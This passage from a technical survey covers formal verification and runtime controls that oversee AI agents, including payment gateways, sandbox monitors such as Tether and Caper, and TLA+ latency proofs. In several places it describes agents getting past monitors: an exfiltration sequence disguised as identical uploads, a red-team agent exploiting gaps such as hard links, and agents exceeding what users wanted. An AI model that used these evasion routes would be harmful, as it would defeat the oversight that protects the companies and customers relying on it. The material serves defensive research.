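Holding the lock during the payment as well would be much slower. If the payment service takes a second to answer, the agent could issue only one refund a second. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, avoids this by checking the budget and reserving the amount in one step. The gateway can then release the lock before it contacts the payment service, and the invariant becomes:

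spent + reserved ≤ limit

This design also needs a liveness property stating that the gateway eventually spends or releases every reservation. If the payment service doesn't respond, the gateway can't determine whether the money went out, so it should keep the reservation until someone finds out. A reservation protects only the total, so the manager can still withdraw the agent's permission between the reservation and the payment.

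Dividing the limit also avoids waiting for a shared lock. Five gateways could each receive $1,000 of a $5,000 daily limit and keep their own totals in local memory. Together they can never exceed $5,000. But a gateway with $300 left has to refuse a $500 refund, even if the other four have spent nothing.

The lock has to cover every tool that counts toward the limit. *Agentao* (2026) describes an agent runtime that checks permissions and then executes the approved calls in batches. It runs independent tools in parallel but runs calls to the same tool one at a time. If a refund tool and a store-credit tool drew on the same daily budget, this rule alone wouldn't stop them from overspending it together.

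Partial protection may not help much. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark of 66 tasks in which agents check something and then act on it after it has changed. Rewriting the prompts, monitoring the state and merging tools reduced the share of runs with such an error only from 12 to 8 percent.

### Running a command before approving it

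The gateway can apply the $1,000 rule because a refund call includes the amount, but a shell command may not show what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that cleans and rebuilds a project. It deletes only temporary files in one project but deletes the source code and its history in another, because each project's files determine what "clean" means.

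The Caper system runs each command in a sandbox without network access and records what happens. A language model reads a short report of the effects and decides whether to keep or discard them. In a test where the harm was hidden inside ordinary-looking tools, 7.8 percent of dangerous tasks ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 35.3 percent for six existing systems. Caper blocked 1 percent of the harmless versions of these tasks, while the same language model without the report blocked 61.8 percent.

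One of the six systems, YoloFS, also observes the effects, but it shows them to the agent after the command has run and relies on the agent to undo them. The agent never undid them in 36 of the 102 dangerous runs, and 33 of those 36 ended in harm. A proof that harmful changes never become permanent therefore requires the verdict to come before the commit, the step that makes them permanent.

Caper can't save time by judging a command while it runs, because the language model needs the finished report. Other systems use trial execution for speed. *AOSpec* (2026) predicts an agent's next action and starts it early, so the result may be ready when the agent asks for it. It excludes actions whose effects it can't isolate, since a wrong guess could send a real payment.

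### Tether

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) presents a system from Google DeepMind and its partners that replaces the language-model judge with a policy written in Lean. In the paper's example, an agent may upload a status report to GitHub but must not send out the company's inventory. The agent uploads the report, overwrites the file with the inventory, and runs the same upload command again. The control has to allow the first upload and deny the second, although the two commands are identical.

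Tether handles each command as follows:

1. It runs the command in a disposable file layer. The command sees the real files, but the layer stores any changes separately.
2. It traces the command's requests to the operating system and holds its network requests at a local proxy.
3. It translates the trace into 11 kinds of action, such as copying a file or uploading one.
4. The policy checks these actions against labels on the files, which range from Public to Secret. A copy takes on the label of the original, so the report becomes Sensitive when the agent copies the inventory over it.
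5. If the policy allows everything, Tether commits the changes to the real files. Otherwise it discards them.

The labels follow the data, so one rule covers any number of intermediate copies. In Dogwood, AWS's language for rules about past events, a developer would need a separate pattern for each number of copies, or a broader rule that also blocks harmless uploads.

Sistla and colleagues prove seven invariants of their 24-rule policy for action sequences of any length. One is that Secret data never leaves the local network. A language model helped write the proofs, and Lean checked them. They also prove properties of the policy language, including that a denial always overrides a permission, as in Cedar.

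The proofs start from the 11 kinds of action, so they assume that step 3 translates the trace correctly. As a precaution, if a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as a copy of the first, even if the script didn't use what it read. The team tested the translation with random sequences of file operations and with an AI agent that tried to get past the monitor. These tests are good evidence for the final version, but they aren't a proof. The agent's success rate fell from 40 percent to zero over three versions as the team fixed the gaps it exposed, such as a missing case for hard links, which give one file two names.

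The main test replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. For comparison, the team ran Auto Mode, the language-model monitor in Anthropic's Claude Code, on the same runs:

| Monitor | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
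| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

Tether's false-positive rate was 2.3 percent on MonitoringBenchHonest and 5.0 percent on LinuxArena. In 50 of the 74 harmless runs it blocked, the agent edited protected files when the task hadn't asked it to, which a company might want to block anyway. In another 17, the agent ran a command, such as a search through every folder, that opened secret files along the way.

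The 100 percent figure covers only runs in which Tether can model every action. It excludes background processes and database queries, which Tether can detect and block but can't yet follow in detail. It also excludes attacks that depend on meaning, such as adding malicious code to a file the agent is allowed to edit. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2 percent of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1 percent of LinuxArena runs need a judgment about content that no formal monitor can make. They refined the policy by testing it on benchmark runs, so its false-positive rate could be higher on unfamiliar work. Because real attacks are rare, most blocks would be false alarms. If one run in a thousand were an attack, Tether would block about 47 harmless runs for each attack it stopped.

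### What a discarded command leaves behind

Tether can undo a command's file changes, but it doesn't hold network requests until the command ends. For each request, it checks everything the command has done so far, then forwards or drops the request. If a script uploads a public file and then tries something forbidden, Tether can discard the script's file changes but can't take back the upload. A denied command can therefore have outside effects, but it remains true that the policy permitted each forwarded request, given everything the command had done up to that point.

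The real files can also change during the trial. If a colleague edits the report before Tether commits its own version, the policy has approved a change to an outdated version of the file. A proof about the trial would apply to the real files only if the commit step also checked that they had not changed.

Tether's file layer builds on a tool called try. *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try* (Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) states that the purpose is to contain accidents and that complete mediation against malicious programs is out of scope. Tether assumes a malicious agent, so it adds protections, including blocking some channels that would bypass its tracing. Its guarantee depends on those additions as well as on the Lean proofs.

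Sistla and colleagues report that the tracing program strace slowed their experiments with Tether, but they give no overhead figure. Caper also uses strace, and its sandbox adds about 0.5 seconds to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one. Its language model takes another 3.2 seconds at the median. At those rates, the sandbox would add about 100 seconds to a run of 200 allowed commands, and the language model would add nearly 11 minutes, a delay that Tether avoids.

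The delay depends heavily on the sandbox's design. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) reports a delay of about 1.8 seconds per operation, or 14.5 percent. *CUA-Sandbox* (2026) reduced the time to set up a copy of a 3.6-gigabyte database from 5.5 seconds to 0.07 seconds by copying data only when something changes it. Neither figure includes the time to trace a command and check it against a policy like Tether's.

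### Stricter checks for irreversible actions

A company could accept weaker guarantees for most actions and keep the strict ones for actions it can't undo. For the refund agent, that might look like this:

| Action | Check | Property that can be proved |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Cached permission, good for 50 uses | At most 50 lookups after a revocation |
| Edit a draft reply | Trial, then commit | A rejected edit changes no real file |
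| Send an email | Hold it until the task ends, then check the whole task | No email leaves before the check |
| Pay a refund | Fresh permission, under a lock that a revocation also needs | No refund leaves the gateway after a revocation |

For 200 actions, ten of them refunds, a fresh 4-millisecond read for each action would take 800 milliseconds in total. Using fresh reads only for the refunds and cached reads for the rest would take about 55 milliseconds. The saving is larger when the check is slow, as with the language-model judge that Agent-Sentry calls for only 3.1 percent of actions.

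*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the approach in the third row. It makes file changes in a temporary copy and holds outgoing messages in an outbox. When the task ends, it checks all the steps together against the user's current permissions and the current policy, then releases or discards everything. This catches leaks that no single step reveals, such as when an agent reads a log containing a password, summarizes it and posts the summary. In the paper's tests, Cordon stopped all 45 risky workflows before any damage, while checks modeled on existing defenses stopped 14. Undoing the file changes took a median of 4.17 milliseconds.

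An outbox doesn't suit every action. If the agent needs a payment's confirmation number for its next step, the payment can't wait until the end of the task, so the control has to check the payment using the evidence available so far.

The proof for such a design also assumes that every irreversible action gets the strict check. This is easy to get wrong. Even looking up an order can be irreversible because, as Parakhin points out, revoking a permission doesn't make an agent forget what it has read. Some actions are only partly reversible. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* notes that another call can shut down a newly created cloud server, but the company may still have to pay for the time it ran. The same action can also belong in different rows. Editing a draft is reversible unless another program automatically sends the draft to customers.

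Claude Code's Auto Mode lets the agent read and edit files within a project but sends shell commands to a language model for review. According to Wu and colleagues, Anthropic reports that this review misses 17 percent of real cases in which an agent goes beyond what the user wanted. When only a language model reviews an action, its error rate can be measured, but there is no invariant to prove.

### Checking the evidence afterwards

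A control can also postpone part of its checking until after the action. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) divides the work among several programs. A gateway approves or denies each action, and a recorder enters it in a signed log. Only the effector has the credentials to carry out actions, and it must wait until the recorder has sealed the entry. A validator later checks the log against five invariants, one of which is that a denied request had no effect. If all five hold, the system issues a certificate.

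The decision and the log entry both come before the action, so they add to its latency. Rhodes and Kang measured the average time on one machine:

| Workload | Without the system | With the system | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | 4.1 ms | 6.8 ms | 65.9% |
| Five-step pipeline | 18.4 ms | 20.9 ms | 13.6% |
| 50 actions in parallel | 61.2 ms | 63.9 ms | 4.4% |

The system adds about 2.7 milliseconds in each case, including 1.1 for the gateway's decision and 0.8 for sealing the log entry. The percentages therefore differ mainly because some workloads take longer than others. A prototype on one machine has no network delay between its parts, so a real deployment would probably be slower. Two actions on the same resource also have to run one at a time, as with the lock on refunds.

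Sealing the entry after the action would save up to 0.8 milliseconds, but a crash between the two steps would leave a payment with no record. "Every payment has a record" would no longer be an invariant. At best, the designer could prove that every payment eventually gets a record, and only if the system can reconstruct the missing entry after a crash. Sealing first has a milder problem. A crash can leave a record of a payment that never happened, but someone can find that error by comparing the log with the bank statement.

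Validation after the action can detect a violation but can't prevent it. In tests, the validator rejected every altered log and every log that showed an action without the gateway's approval. Rhodes and Kang also argue, in a written proof, that a log can pass validation despite a violation only if someone breaks the cryptography or the deployment fails in one of a few ways, such as an action never reaching the log. They don't estimate how likely those failures are. In practice, the guarantee depends heavily on the effector being the only program with the credentials.

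The validator checks that the permission was valid when the recorder sealed the entry, not when the effector acted. If the manager withdraws the permission between those two moments, the refund still goes out and the log still passes validation.

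## Can these tools prove a limit on latency?

A benchmark measures how long a control took on the requests tested. A company might want a stronger guarantee, for example that the refund gateway always reaches a verdict within 30 milliseconds. An ordinary TLA+ proof can't provide this, because the model specifies the order of steps such as approve, revoke and execute, but not how long they take.

Designers can add time to the model and prove a worst-case latency limit, but the limit depends on the step times they assume. They need a different kind of tool for latency percentiles.

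### What TLA+ can express

Hillel Wayne, who teaches TLA+, explains in *What TLA+ can and can't check* (2026) that a TLA+ safety property applies to one state or one step at a time, so it can't directly express "the computer turns on within ten steps" or anything about real time. Designers can often get around this by adding a variable that records what has happened so far, as "late" does in the refund model. A variable for the clock can track time in the same way.

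A limit that is harder to avoid is that TLA+ can only check properties of individual runs. "The p95 latency is 5 milliseconds" describes many runs together, so no single slow run violates it, and TLC has no counterexample to search for. Wayne gives this kind of statement as an example of what TLA+ can't naturally check.

### Adding a clock

Abadi and Lamport (1994), in *An Old-Fashioned Recipe for Real Time*, represent the clock with an ordinary variable called "now". Some steps advance the clock and change nothing else, while the system's own steps take no time. An upper bound on an action stops the clock from passing the action's deadline until the action has happened. A lower bound prevents the action from happening too early.

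Suppose the refund gateway has to read a permission from the state store. It waits up to 3 ticks of the clock for an answer, then retries for up to 2 ticks. If it still has no answer, it stops waiting. Evaluating the policy takes at most 1 tick. In the model, "left" counts down the time remaining in the current phase:

```
Init    ≜ phase = "read" ∧ left = 3 ∧ now = 0

Tick    ≜ phase ≠ "done" ∧ left > 0
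          ∧ left' = left − 1 ∧ now' = now + 1 ∧ phase' = phase

Timeout ≜ phase = "read" ∧ left = 0
          ∧ phase' = "retry" ∧ left' = 2 ∧ now' = now

Finish  ≜ phase ∈ {"read", "retry"}
          ∧ phase' = "evaluate" ∧ left' = 1 ∧ now' = now

Decide  ≜ phase = "evaluate"
          ∧ phase' = "done" ∧ left' = 0 ∧ now' = now
```

The invariant is now that latency is at most 6 ticks. TLC can check it by visiting 26 states. In the slowest run, the read takes 3 ticks, the retry 2 and the evaluation 1.

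A TLAPS user could prove the same limit from the sum `now + left`, which is always 3 during the read, 5 during the retry and at most 6 during the evaluation. Ticks don't change the sum, because each one raises `now` and lowers `left` by the same amount.

The model meets its deadlines by stopping the clock, which may seem odd. Abadi and Lamport respond that a TLA formula describes what happens but not how. The formula specifies only that the gateway acts before the clock reaches a certain value. It does not show whether the real gateway does so.

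Stopping the clock can also hide mistakes. If someone adds a rule that evaluation takes at least 2 ticks but forgets to raise the existing 1-tick maximum, the gateway can't decide before 2 ticks have passed and the clock can't go beyond 1. Time stops and no request ever gets a verdict, but now ≤ 6 is still true. Abadi and Lamport therefore require that the clock can keep advancing forever from every state the system can reach. They prove that a model meets this requirement if, roughly, no minimum delay is longer than a maximum delay that applies at the same time. TLC would report the faulty example as a deadlock unless the user has turned off deadlock detection.

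This model covers one request, so its clock never passes 6. In a gateway that runs indefinitely, "now" would keep growing, so TLC would never run out of new states. TLA+'s *How to approach modeling time?* recommends using only countdown timers like "left", which stay within fixed limits.

### Where the six ticks come from

If a tick is 5 milliseconds, the limit is 30 milliseconds. The gateway enforces the first 5 ticks, because it stops waiting however slow the state store is. The last tick depends on an assumption about how fast the gateway's computer runs. The timeouts also depend on the timer going off promptly, and it may go off late if the operating system pauses the program.

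Without a timeout, the limit also depends on the network. *TPTL-dist* (Enríquez Mendoza, Speight and Rahli, 2026) presents a logic with time built in, so users don't have to update a clock variable by hand. In one example, an agent sends a message to a second agent, which immediately forwards it to the others. If every message arrives within time T, the others receive it within 2T. But ProVerif assumes that an attacker can block messages, in which case no such T exists. *On Latency-Optimal Implementations of the Timestamp Object* (2026) measures latency in message delays because an algorithm can't control how long messages take.

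A proof can also leave the times as unknowns. Zhang, Sharma and Kapritsos (2023), in *Performal*, prove such formulas for working programs. In a simple example, a main server sends a request to its backups, waits for all of them to confirm, and then replies to the client. The reply goes out within:

send request + process request + process confirmation + 2 × queueing + 2 × message delay

The formula holds on any hardware. Zhang and colleagues get a figure in milliseconds by measuring each part separately and combining the measurements. They tested this on ten machines that pass a lock around a ring. The estimated maximum for one round was 74.9 milliseconds, but the slowest round they observed took 6.7 milliseconds. The estimate assumes that every step takes its longest measured time in the same round, which almost never happens. The estimates were close to the observed times up to about the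 90th percentile.

The formula can be useful even without measurements. ZooKeeper, a widely used service for coordinating servers, had a bug that made it take minutes instead of seconds to start. The formula for the faulty version included the time spent sending a full copy of the data to servers that already had it, and the formula for the corrected version did not.

### Why percentiles need probabilities

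Suppose a decision needs four reads, one after another. Each takes 1 millisecond with probability 0.99 and 20 milliseconds otherwise, independently of the others:

| Slow reads | Total time | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 ms | 96.06% |
| 1 | 23 ms | 3.88% |
| 2 or more | 42–80 ms | 0.06% |

The reads have a p95 latency of 4 milliseconds and a p99 of 23 milliseconds. A TLA+ model with a clock could prove only that they never take more than 80 milliseconds. It can't express that a read taking 80 milliseconds is extremely unlikely. Abadi and Lamport acknowledge that TLA can't express even an average delay.

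The percentiles depend heavily on the assumed probabilities. If 1.5 percent of reads are slow instead of 1 percent, the p95 rises from 4 to 23 milliseconds. The percentiles also depend on the assumption that each read is slow independently of the others. If an overloaded state store slows all four reads at once, 99 percent of decisions take 4 milliseconds and the other 1 percent take 80. The p99 then falls to 4 milliseconds, even though 80-millisecond decisions have become far more common. Zhang and colleagues also assume independence when they combine their measurements.

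### UPPAAL and PRISM

UPPAAL is a model checker for timed automata, which are state diagrams with clocks. All the clocks run at the same speed, and a step can reset a clock to zero or require that it has reached a certain value. For the refund gateway, UPPAAL would search for a run in which more than 6 units of time pass before the verdict. Its clocks measure continuous time, so the search also covers fractional delays, such as 2.7 ticks.

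In *Real Time is Really Simple* (2005), Lamport compared UPPAAL with TLC. Neither was clearly better on a distributed algorithm, while UPPAAL was clearly better on a simpler one. UPPAAL ran out of memory when one timing parameter was much larger than another. Runtime controls can easily have this problem. In a model with 5-microsecond ticks, a 5-microsecond policy decision would take one tick and a ten-minute wait for a manager would take 120 million. It is better to use one-second ticks and round the policy decision up to one tick.

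Using a timed model checker such as UPPAAL doesn't by itself prove a limit on latency. In *Policy Design in Zero-Trust Distributed Networks*, Sandjaja, Majeed and colleagues (2025) used UPPAAL to model a system that rechecks users' identities at every access request. They examined whether the system could get stuck and whether it always repeated the check. They measured policy-check times in a separate prototype, so those times are benchmark results, not proven limits.

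PRISM, which ProbGuard uses to estimate the risk of a violation, can also be used to find latency percentiles. The user gives each step a probability and asks, for example, how likely the four reads are to finish within 4 milliseconds. PRISM would return 96.06 percent. Because that is above 95 percent, and the reads can't finish any sooner, the p95 is 4 milliseconds. The calculation is exact for the model, but the probabilities come from measurements or assumptions.

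Another method is to simulate the design many times. *A Formal Framework for Predicting Distributed System Performance under Faults* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines a model of a system with a library of faults and uses statistical analysis to predict latency and throughput. This can show how a design might perform when machines fail, before anyone builds it.

### When a delay makes the agent unsafe

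For some agents, a delay is dangerous in itself. Su, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems*, trained a neural network to drive a simulated car with no delay between seeing the road and acting. They then added a fixed delay:

| Delay | Probability of leaving the lane |
|---|---|
| 0.10 s | 0.01% |
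| 0.15 s | 3.3% |
| 0.20 s | 23.2% |
| 0.30 s | 54.2% |

The network drove well with a delay of 0.1 seconds but very badly with a delay of 0.2 seconds. A control that added 0.1 seconds to each decision could therefore make the car much less safe, even if every verdict was correct.

Su and colleagues designed a switch that hands the car to a simpler, rule-based controller if new road information doesn't arrive in time. They modeled the switch as a timed automaton, then calculated probabilities by replacing each timing condition, such as "the information arrives within 0.1 seconds", with the chance that it holds. They assumed that delays roughly follow an exponential distribution with an average of 0.2 seconds, so about 39 percent would be shorter than 0.1 seconds. Model checking then helped them choose a mix of two backup controllers and two time limits, 0.1 and 0.2 seconds.

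They tested this mix in the simulator with random delays. The middle column gives the 10th percentile of the time to collision, so a higher number is safer:

| Average delay | Time to collision without → with switch | Probability of leaving the lane without → with switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 s | 17.6 → 17.3 s | 0.6% → 4.1% |
| 0.20 s | 14.5 → 23.7 s | 11.5% → 17.2% |
| 0.30 s | 12.7 → 37.7 s | 28.5% → 35.7% |

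With longer delays, the switch kept the car further from other vehicles but made it leave its lane more often. The backup controllers considered only the distance and time to other vehicles, which probably explains the tradeoff. With an average delay of 0.1 seconds, the switch made both measures worse.

The model's probabilities were estimates, so Su and colleagues changed each of them by up to 15 percent. The median results barely moved, although individual results varied more. This is reassuring about small errors in the probabilities, but it doesn't test whether delays follow the assumed distribution.

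### A verdict that arrives too late

In *The Economics of Autonomy*, Kiggundu, Zentarra and colleagues describe GIRAF, a framework for monitoring the risk of AI agents in future 6G mobile networks. They point out that a safety check can itself cause a failure if it takes longer than the agent has to act, because the situation may have changed by the time the check finishes. A car at 108 kilometers per hour travels 6 meters during a 0.2-second check.

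In simulation, an SMT-based check took about 25 milliseconds at the shallowest level and over 3,000 at the deepest, against a deadline of 25. GIRAF therefore reserves the deeper checks for situations with a high risk score. A possible flaw is that a late check raises the risk score, which calls for a deeper check that takes even longer.

A limit on latency doesn't show how old the information behind a verdict is. In the six-tick example, the state store might read the permission immediately, but its answer might take 3 ticks to arrive. By the end of the evaluation, the information is 4 ticks old. If the gateway also accepts a late answer to its first request during the retry, the information can be 6 ticks old. To prove that the information is never more than 4 ticks old, the designer would have to make the gateway ignore such late answers and add a variable that records when the store read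 the permission.

### Allow, block or wait

The six-tick model leaves open what the gateway should decide if the state store never answers. Each choice gives up a different property:

| When time runs out | Property lost |
|---|---|
| Allow the refund | No refund goes out without a valid permission (safety) |
| Block the refund | Every valid refund is eventually paid (liveness) |
| Keep waiting | Every request gets a verdict within 6 ticks |

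If the gateway allows the refund, TLC can find a short counterexample in which the manager withdraws the permission, both reads time out and the refund goes out. An attacker could cause the timeouts by flooding the state store with requests until it stops responding.

Blocking preserves safety if the check and the payment form one indivisible step. It also satisfies the property "every request is eventually paid or refused", because a refusal counts. But a customer who is owed a refund might never receive it. To prove that the customer is eventually paid, the designer must assume that the agent keeps trying and that the store eventually answers in time. An attacker who floods the store can still stop all refunds for as long as the attack lasts.

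The length of the deadline determines how often this choice arises. With the four reads above, a 10-millisecond deadline would expire whenever at least one read was slow, which would happen about eight times in a task with 200 actions. A 25-millisecond deadline would expire only if at least two reads were slow, and only about 11 percent of 200-action tasks would have any timeout. The longer deadline therefore avoids nearly all the timeouts, and most decisions still take 4 milliseconds.

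A company could also choose a limited fallback, much as the simulated car switches to a simpler controller. For example, the gateway could allow up to ten refunds of at most $20 each while the state store is down. The strict safety property would no longer hold, but the designer could prove that each outage costs at most $200 in wrongly paid refunds. Each gateway would have to count these refunds in its own memory, so with five gateways the limit would be $1,000.

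## Does the proof hold for the code that runs?

Most of the proofs so far concern models, policies and message designs. Despite such a proof, a refund can still go out wrongly for three reasons:

- The code doesn't behave like the model.
- The code is right, but the refund never passes through it because the agent has another way to reach the payment service.
- The code enforces exactly the property that the designer wrote down, but the company wanted something else, as with the rule that stopped John from refunding exactly $500.

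### Matching the code to the model

The strongest link between the two is a refinement proof, which shows that every run of the code corresponds to a run the model permits. Whoever writes the proof first defines which states of the code correspond to which states of the model, then proves two things:

1. The code starts in a state that corresponds to one of the model's starting states.
2. Whenever the code takes a step, the model can take a matching step or stay as it is, and the two states still correspond.

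In the refund design that checks and pays in one step, the code might read the permission first and then pay. The read changes nothing in the model, so it needs no matching step there. The payment must match the model's single step, which requires a valid permission at that moment. If the manager withdraws the permission between the read and the payment, the code can still pay but the model can't, so condition 2 fails and the proof can't succeed. If the code holds a lock that a withdrawal also needs, the permission can't change between the read and the payment, and condition 2 holds.

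Few people write refinement proofs for distributed programs. Merz (2025), in *Trace Validation for TLA+*, calls such proofs "tedious, if possible at all" and points out that these programs are far more detailed than TLA+ specifications and divide their work into different steps. Most developers who want to check that their code matches the model rely on tests.

### SoundGate

Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, presents an unusually thorough example. SoundGate is a runtime control, written in Rust, for a common defect in agent software: pausing or cancelling an agent doesn't reliably stop all of its actions from taking effect. Each tool submits its action to SoundGate and carries it out only after SoundGate releases it. SoundGate follows four rules:

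- An action that needs approval waits until someone decides.
- A rejected action never goes out, even if the agent submits it again.
- The same action goes out at most once.
- After someone cancels a run, none of its later actions goes out.

SoundGate identifies an action by its run and a key, such as "refund for order 1042". Khan checked the rules with four tools:

| Tool | What it examined | Result |
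|---|---|---|
| Verus, a verifier for Rust | A model that follows the Rust code line by line, handling one request at a time | All 11 items verified |
| TLC | A TLA+ model with requests, decisions and cancellations in any order | No violation in 74,805,201 states |
| TLAPS | The same TLA+ model, with any number of runs and keys | All 68 proof obligations proved |
| Loom, which tries every ordering of a small program's threads | The deployed Rust code, with two threads | No violation in three tests |

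TLC's largest search covered four runs and three keys and took about 29 minutes on 16 threads. It visited every reachable state, whereas the two-agent search for the Agent Control Protocol filled the disk before finishing. TLC estimated a 0.18 percent chance that a fingerprint collision had made it skip a state.

The TLAPS proof depends on how SoundGate deletes old records. To save memory, it deletes its records of a run's individual actions once the run has closed. A late duplicate of an old refund could then look like a new one, so SoundGate checks whether the run is closed before it looks up the action. The invariant includes the condition that a closed run has no action records.

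Only Loom checked the deployed code, and only in small tests. Khan also tried Kani, a tool that checks Rust code directly, but its search got stuck in the standard library. Khan then used conformance testing to connect the model to the code, running both on the same inputs and comparing the results. Cedar's developers do something similar with their Lean model. Across 12 million random operations, SoundGate's code and the model never differed in their verdicts or resulting states. For two runs and two keys, Khan also compared all 20 possible operations from each of the 729 states and found no difference.

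This work exposed two bugs during development. Random testing found that an agent could resubmit a waiting action and mark it as not needing approval. SoundGate released the action but left the original request in the queue, so a later approval released it again. Model checking found that someone could reject an action that had already been released, and SoundGate then recorded it as both released and rejected.

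### Why 12 million matching operations aren't a proof

If n random operations reveal no difference, one can be 95 percent confident that the chance of a difference per operation is below about 3/n. For 12 million operations, this bound is one in four million. SoundGate can handle about 12,000 operations a second while saving each one to disk, so at full load the bound would still allow a difference every five or six minutes. The bound also assumes that real operations resemble the random ones, but an attacker would look for operations that don't.

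Running more random operations wouldn't reveal errors that the tests can't reach. Khan planted five errors in the code to see whether the tests would detect them. The exhaustive comparison caught four. It missed the fifth, a weakened check that matters only when a decision and a cancellation arrive together, because the conformance tests run one operation at a time. Loom caught that one. A refinement proof covering threads would have had to deal with this case. Khan therefore describes the conformance results as evidence of refinement rather than a proof.

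Fixed test vectors, such as those for the Agent Control Protocol, cover even less, because they check the code's output against the expected answer only for the listed inputs.

### What SoundGate costs

All these checks run before deployment. What remains at runtime is the decision, the trip to SoundGate and, if the company wants records to survive a crash, a write to disk:

| Measurement | Median time | Rate |
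|---|---|---|
| Decision alone | About 0.0003 ms | – |
| Request from a program on the same computer | 0.053 ms | – |
| Write in a customer-service task, with automatic approval | 1.1 ms | – |
| Release saved to disk, one client | 9.7 ms | 124 per second |
| Release saved to disk, 128 clients | 6.9 ms | 11,984 per second |

Khan's summary reports two of these results together, about 1 millisecond per write and about 12,000 durable releases a second, but they probably come from different setups. The 1.1 milliseconds covers submission, approval and release, yet it is far less than the 9.7 milliseconds that one durable release takes, so SoundGate apparently kept its records in memory in that test. The test also covered only 20 writes, all of which SoundGate released, in tasks that lasted 30 to 40 seconds each.

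The higher rate comes from batching. With 128 clients waiting, one disk operation records about 116 releases on average. A single agent doesn't benefit from this, so 200 writes in a row would take it about two seconds, regardless of SoundGate's total capacity. Batching doesn't weaken the rule against releasing an action twice, because SoundGate replies only after the disk operation has finished. A crash can lose a reply but not the record of a release. Khan argues this in a short written proof, separate from the machine-checked ones.

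SoundGate can also keep copies on three machines. Raft, a widely used protocol, keeps the copies in agreement, but Khan's proofs don't cover the Raft library. With all three copies on one computer and one client, a release took 0.42 milliseconds, faster than writing to disk. With a simulated 10-millisecond round trip between machines, it took 21.5 milliseconds, and the rate fell to 26 a second.

### Checking logs against the model

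Trace validation tests whether a real run fits a TLA+ model. Chamayou, Loillier and colleagues (2024), in *Validating System Executions with the TLA+ Tools*, break it into four steps:

1. Each machine logs the relevant events.
2. A program merges the logs into one.
3. A second specification, built around the log, generates T, the set of all runs that fit it.
4. A tool checks whether T shares at least one run with S, the set of runs the design permits (T ∩ S ≠ ∅).

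More than one run may fit because the log doesn't have to record every variable. Suppose the refund design checks the permission again as it pays, and the log contains "approve, revoke, pay". No run the model allows fits that log, so either the code or the model is wrong. But if the log omits the revocation, "approve, pay" fits a run the model allows, and the error goes unnoticed. The same happens if two machines' clocks disagree and the merged log puts the revocation after the payment.

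A passing log doesn't show that future runs will pass. But trace validation examines the real program, including the threads and libraries that a model usually leaves out, and it can use real traffic. *How we continuously validate formal specifications in production* (Couvrat, 2026) describes FETCh, which the monitoring company Datadog built to compare production behavior with TLA+ specifications. FETCh exposed a subtle bug that conventional testing had missed.

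In trace validation, only the logging has to happen while the customer waits. The comparison can run later on another machine, so its speed doesn't affect decision latency. Like the validator in *Proof of Execution*, trace validation can detect a wrong refund but not prevent one.

Models also go out of date as the code changes. MongoDB (2025) describes a workflow in which engineers write a specification just before the code and update the two together. They then check traces against the model, generate tests from it, or do both.

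*Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026), from the software-testing company Antithesis, combines trace validation with proof. Researchers proved the Raft protocol correct years ago, yet Antithesis has found bugs in every major Raft library it has tested. Developers change the protocol to make it faster or add features that the original proofs don't cover.

The company studied two Raft libraries, from etcd and HashiCorp. Claude Fable 5.2 wrote TLA+ models based on the code, and people reviewed the safety properties. The team then alternated between model checking, testing the real libraries and attempting proofs. Each exposed bugs in the code or gaps in the models, and the team kept fixing them until the proofs succeeded and every test run matched the model. One proved property is that no two machines ever apply different changes at the same position in their shared history.

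A model derived from code may copy the code's bugs. If the property being proved is independent of the code, the proof then fails and reveals the bug. The final proofs cover every run of the modeled designs, including features such as leadership transfers, but the link between the models and the code comes from tests. Code that no test reached could therefore behave differently from the model.

### Proving the code itself

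In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) prove properties of a program that they then compile and run. They verified PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents, in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Their proof treats the language model as a function with no code that can return any action of four permitted kinds. The proof has to succeed for all of these actions, so the result holds even if an attacker controls the model completely.

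The policy lets the agent read files only in its own workspace, call only approved tools and take a limited number of steps. The refinement proof has two conditions much like those above, and it also requires that every outside effect of the code match an effect in the specification and that the match preserve the policy. Dafny checked each path through the program in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds, and this check runs once per version rather than once per action.

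Dafny then translates the verified program into Python. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that their theorem doesn't cover the running Python. Users must trust the translation, Python itself and the small piece of code that turns the language model's text into an action. The proof also leaves out concurrency, so it doesn't show whether two refunds arriving together could use the same approval.

A proof can also start from production code. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) verifies 16,700 lines of Rust, including parts of the cryptographic library SymCrypt. The tool Aeneas turned the Rust into a Lean model, and AI agents wrote the proofs. The Lean development has 237,000 lines, about 14 for each line of Rust. The developers had written the Rust for speed rather than for ease of proof, so verification didn't require a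 slower program.

*Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) announces a Google DeepMind proof about the machine instructions that the processor runs. The proof covers the core protections in Signal's encryption, which WhatsApp also uses. AI agents described the processor's instructions and memory in Lean, then proved that the compiled code has the required security properties, such as keeping messages protected before and after an attacker temporarily gains access to a device. Because the proof is about the compiled code, it doesn't depend on the compiler being correct.

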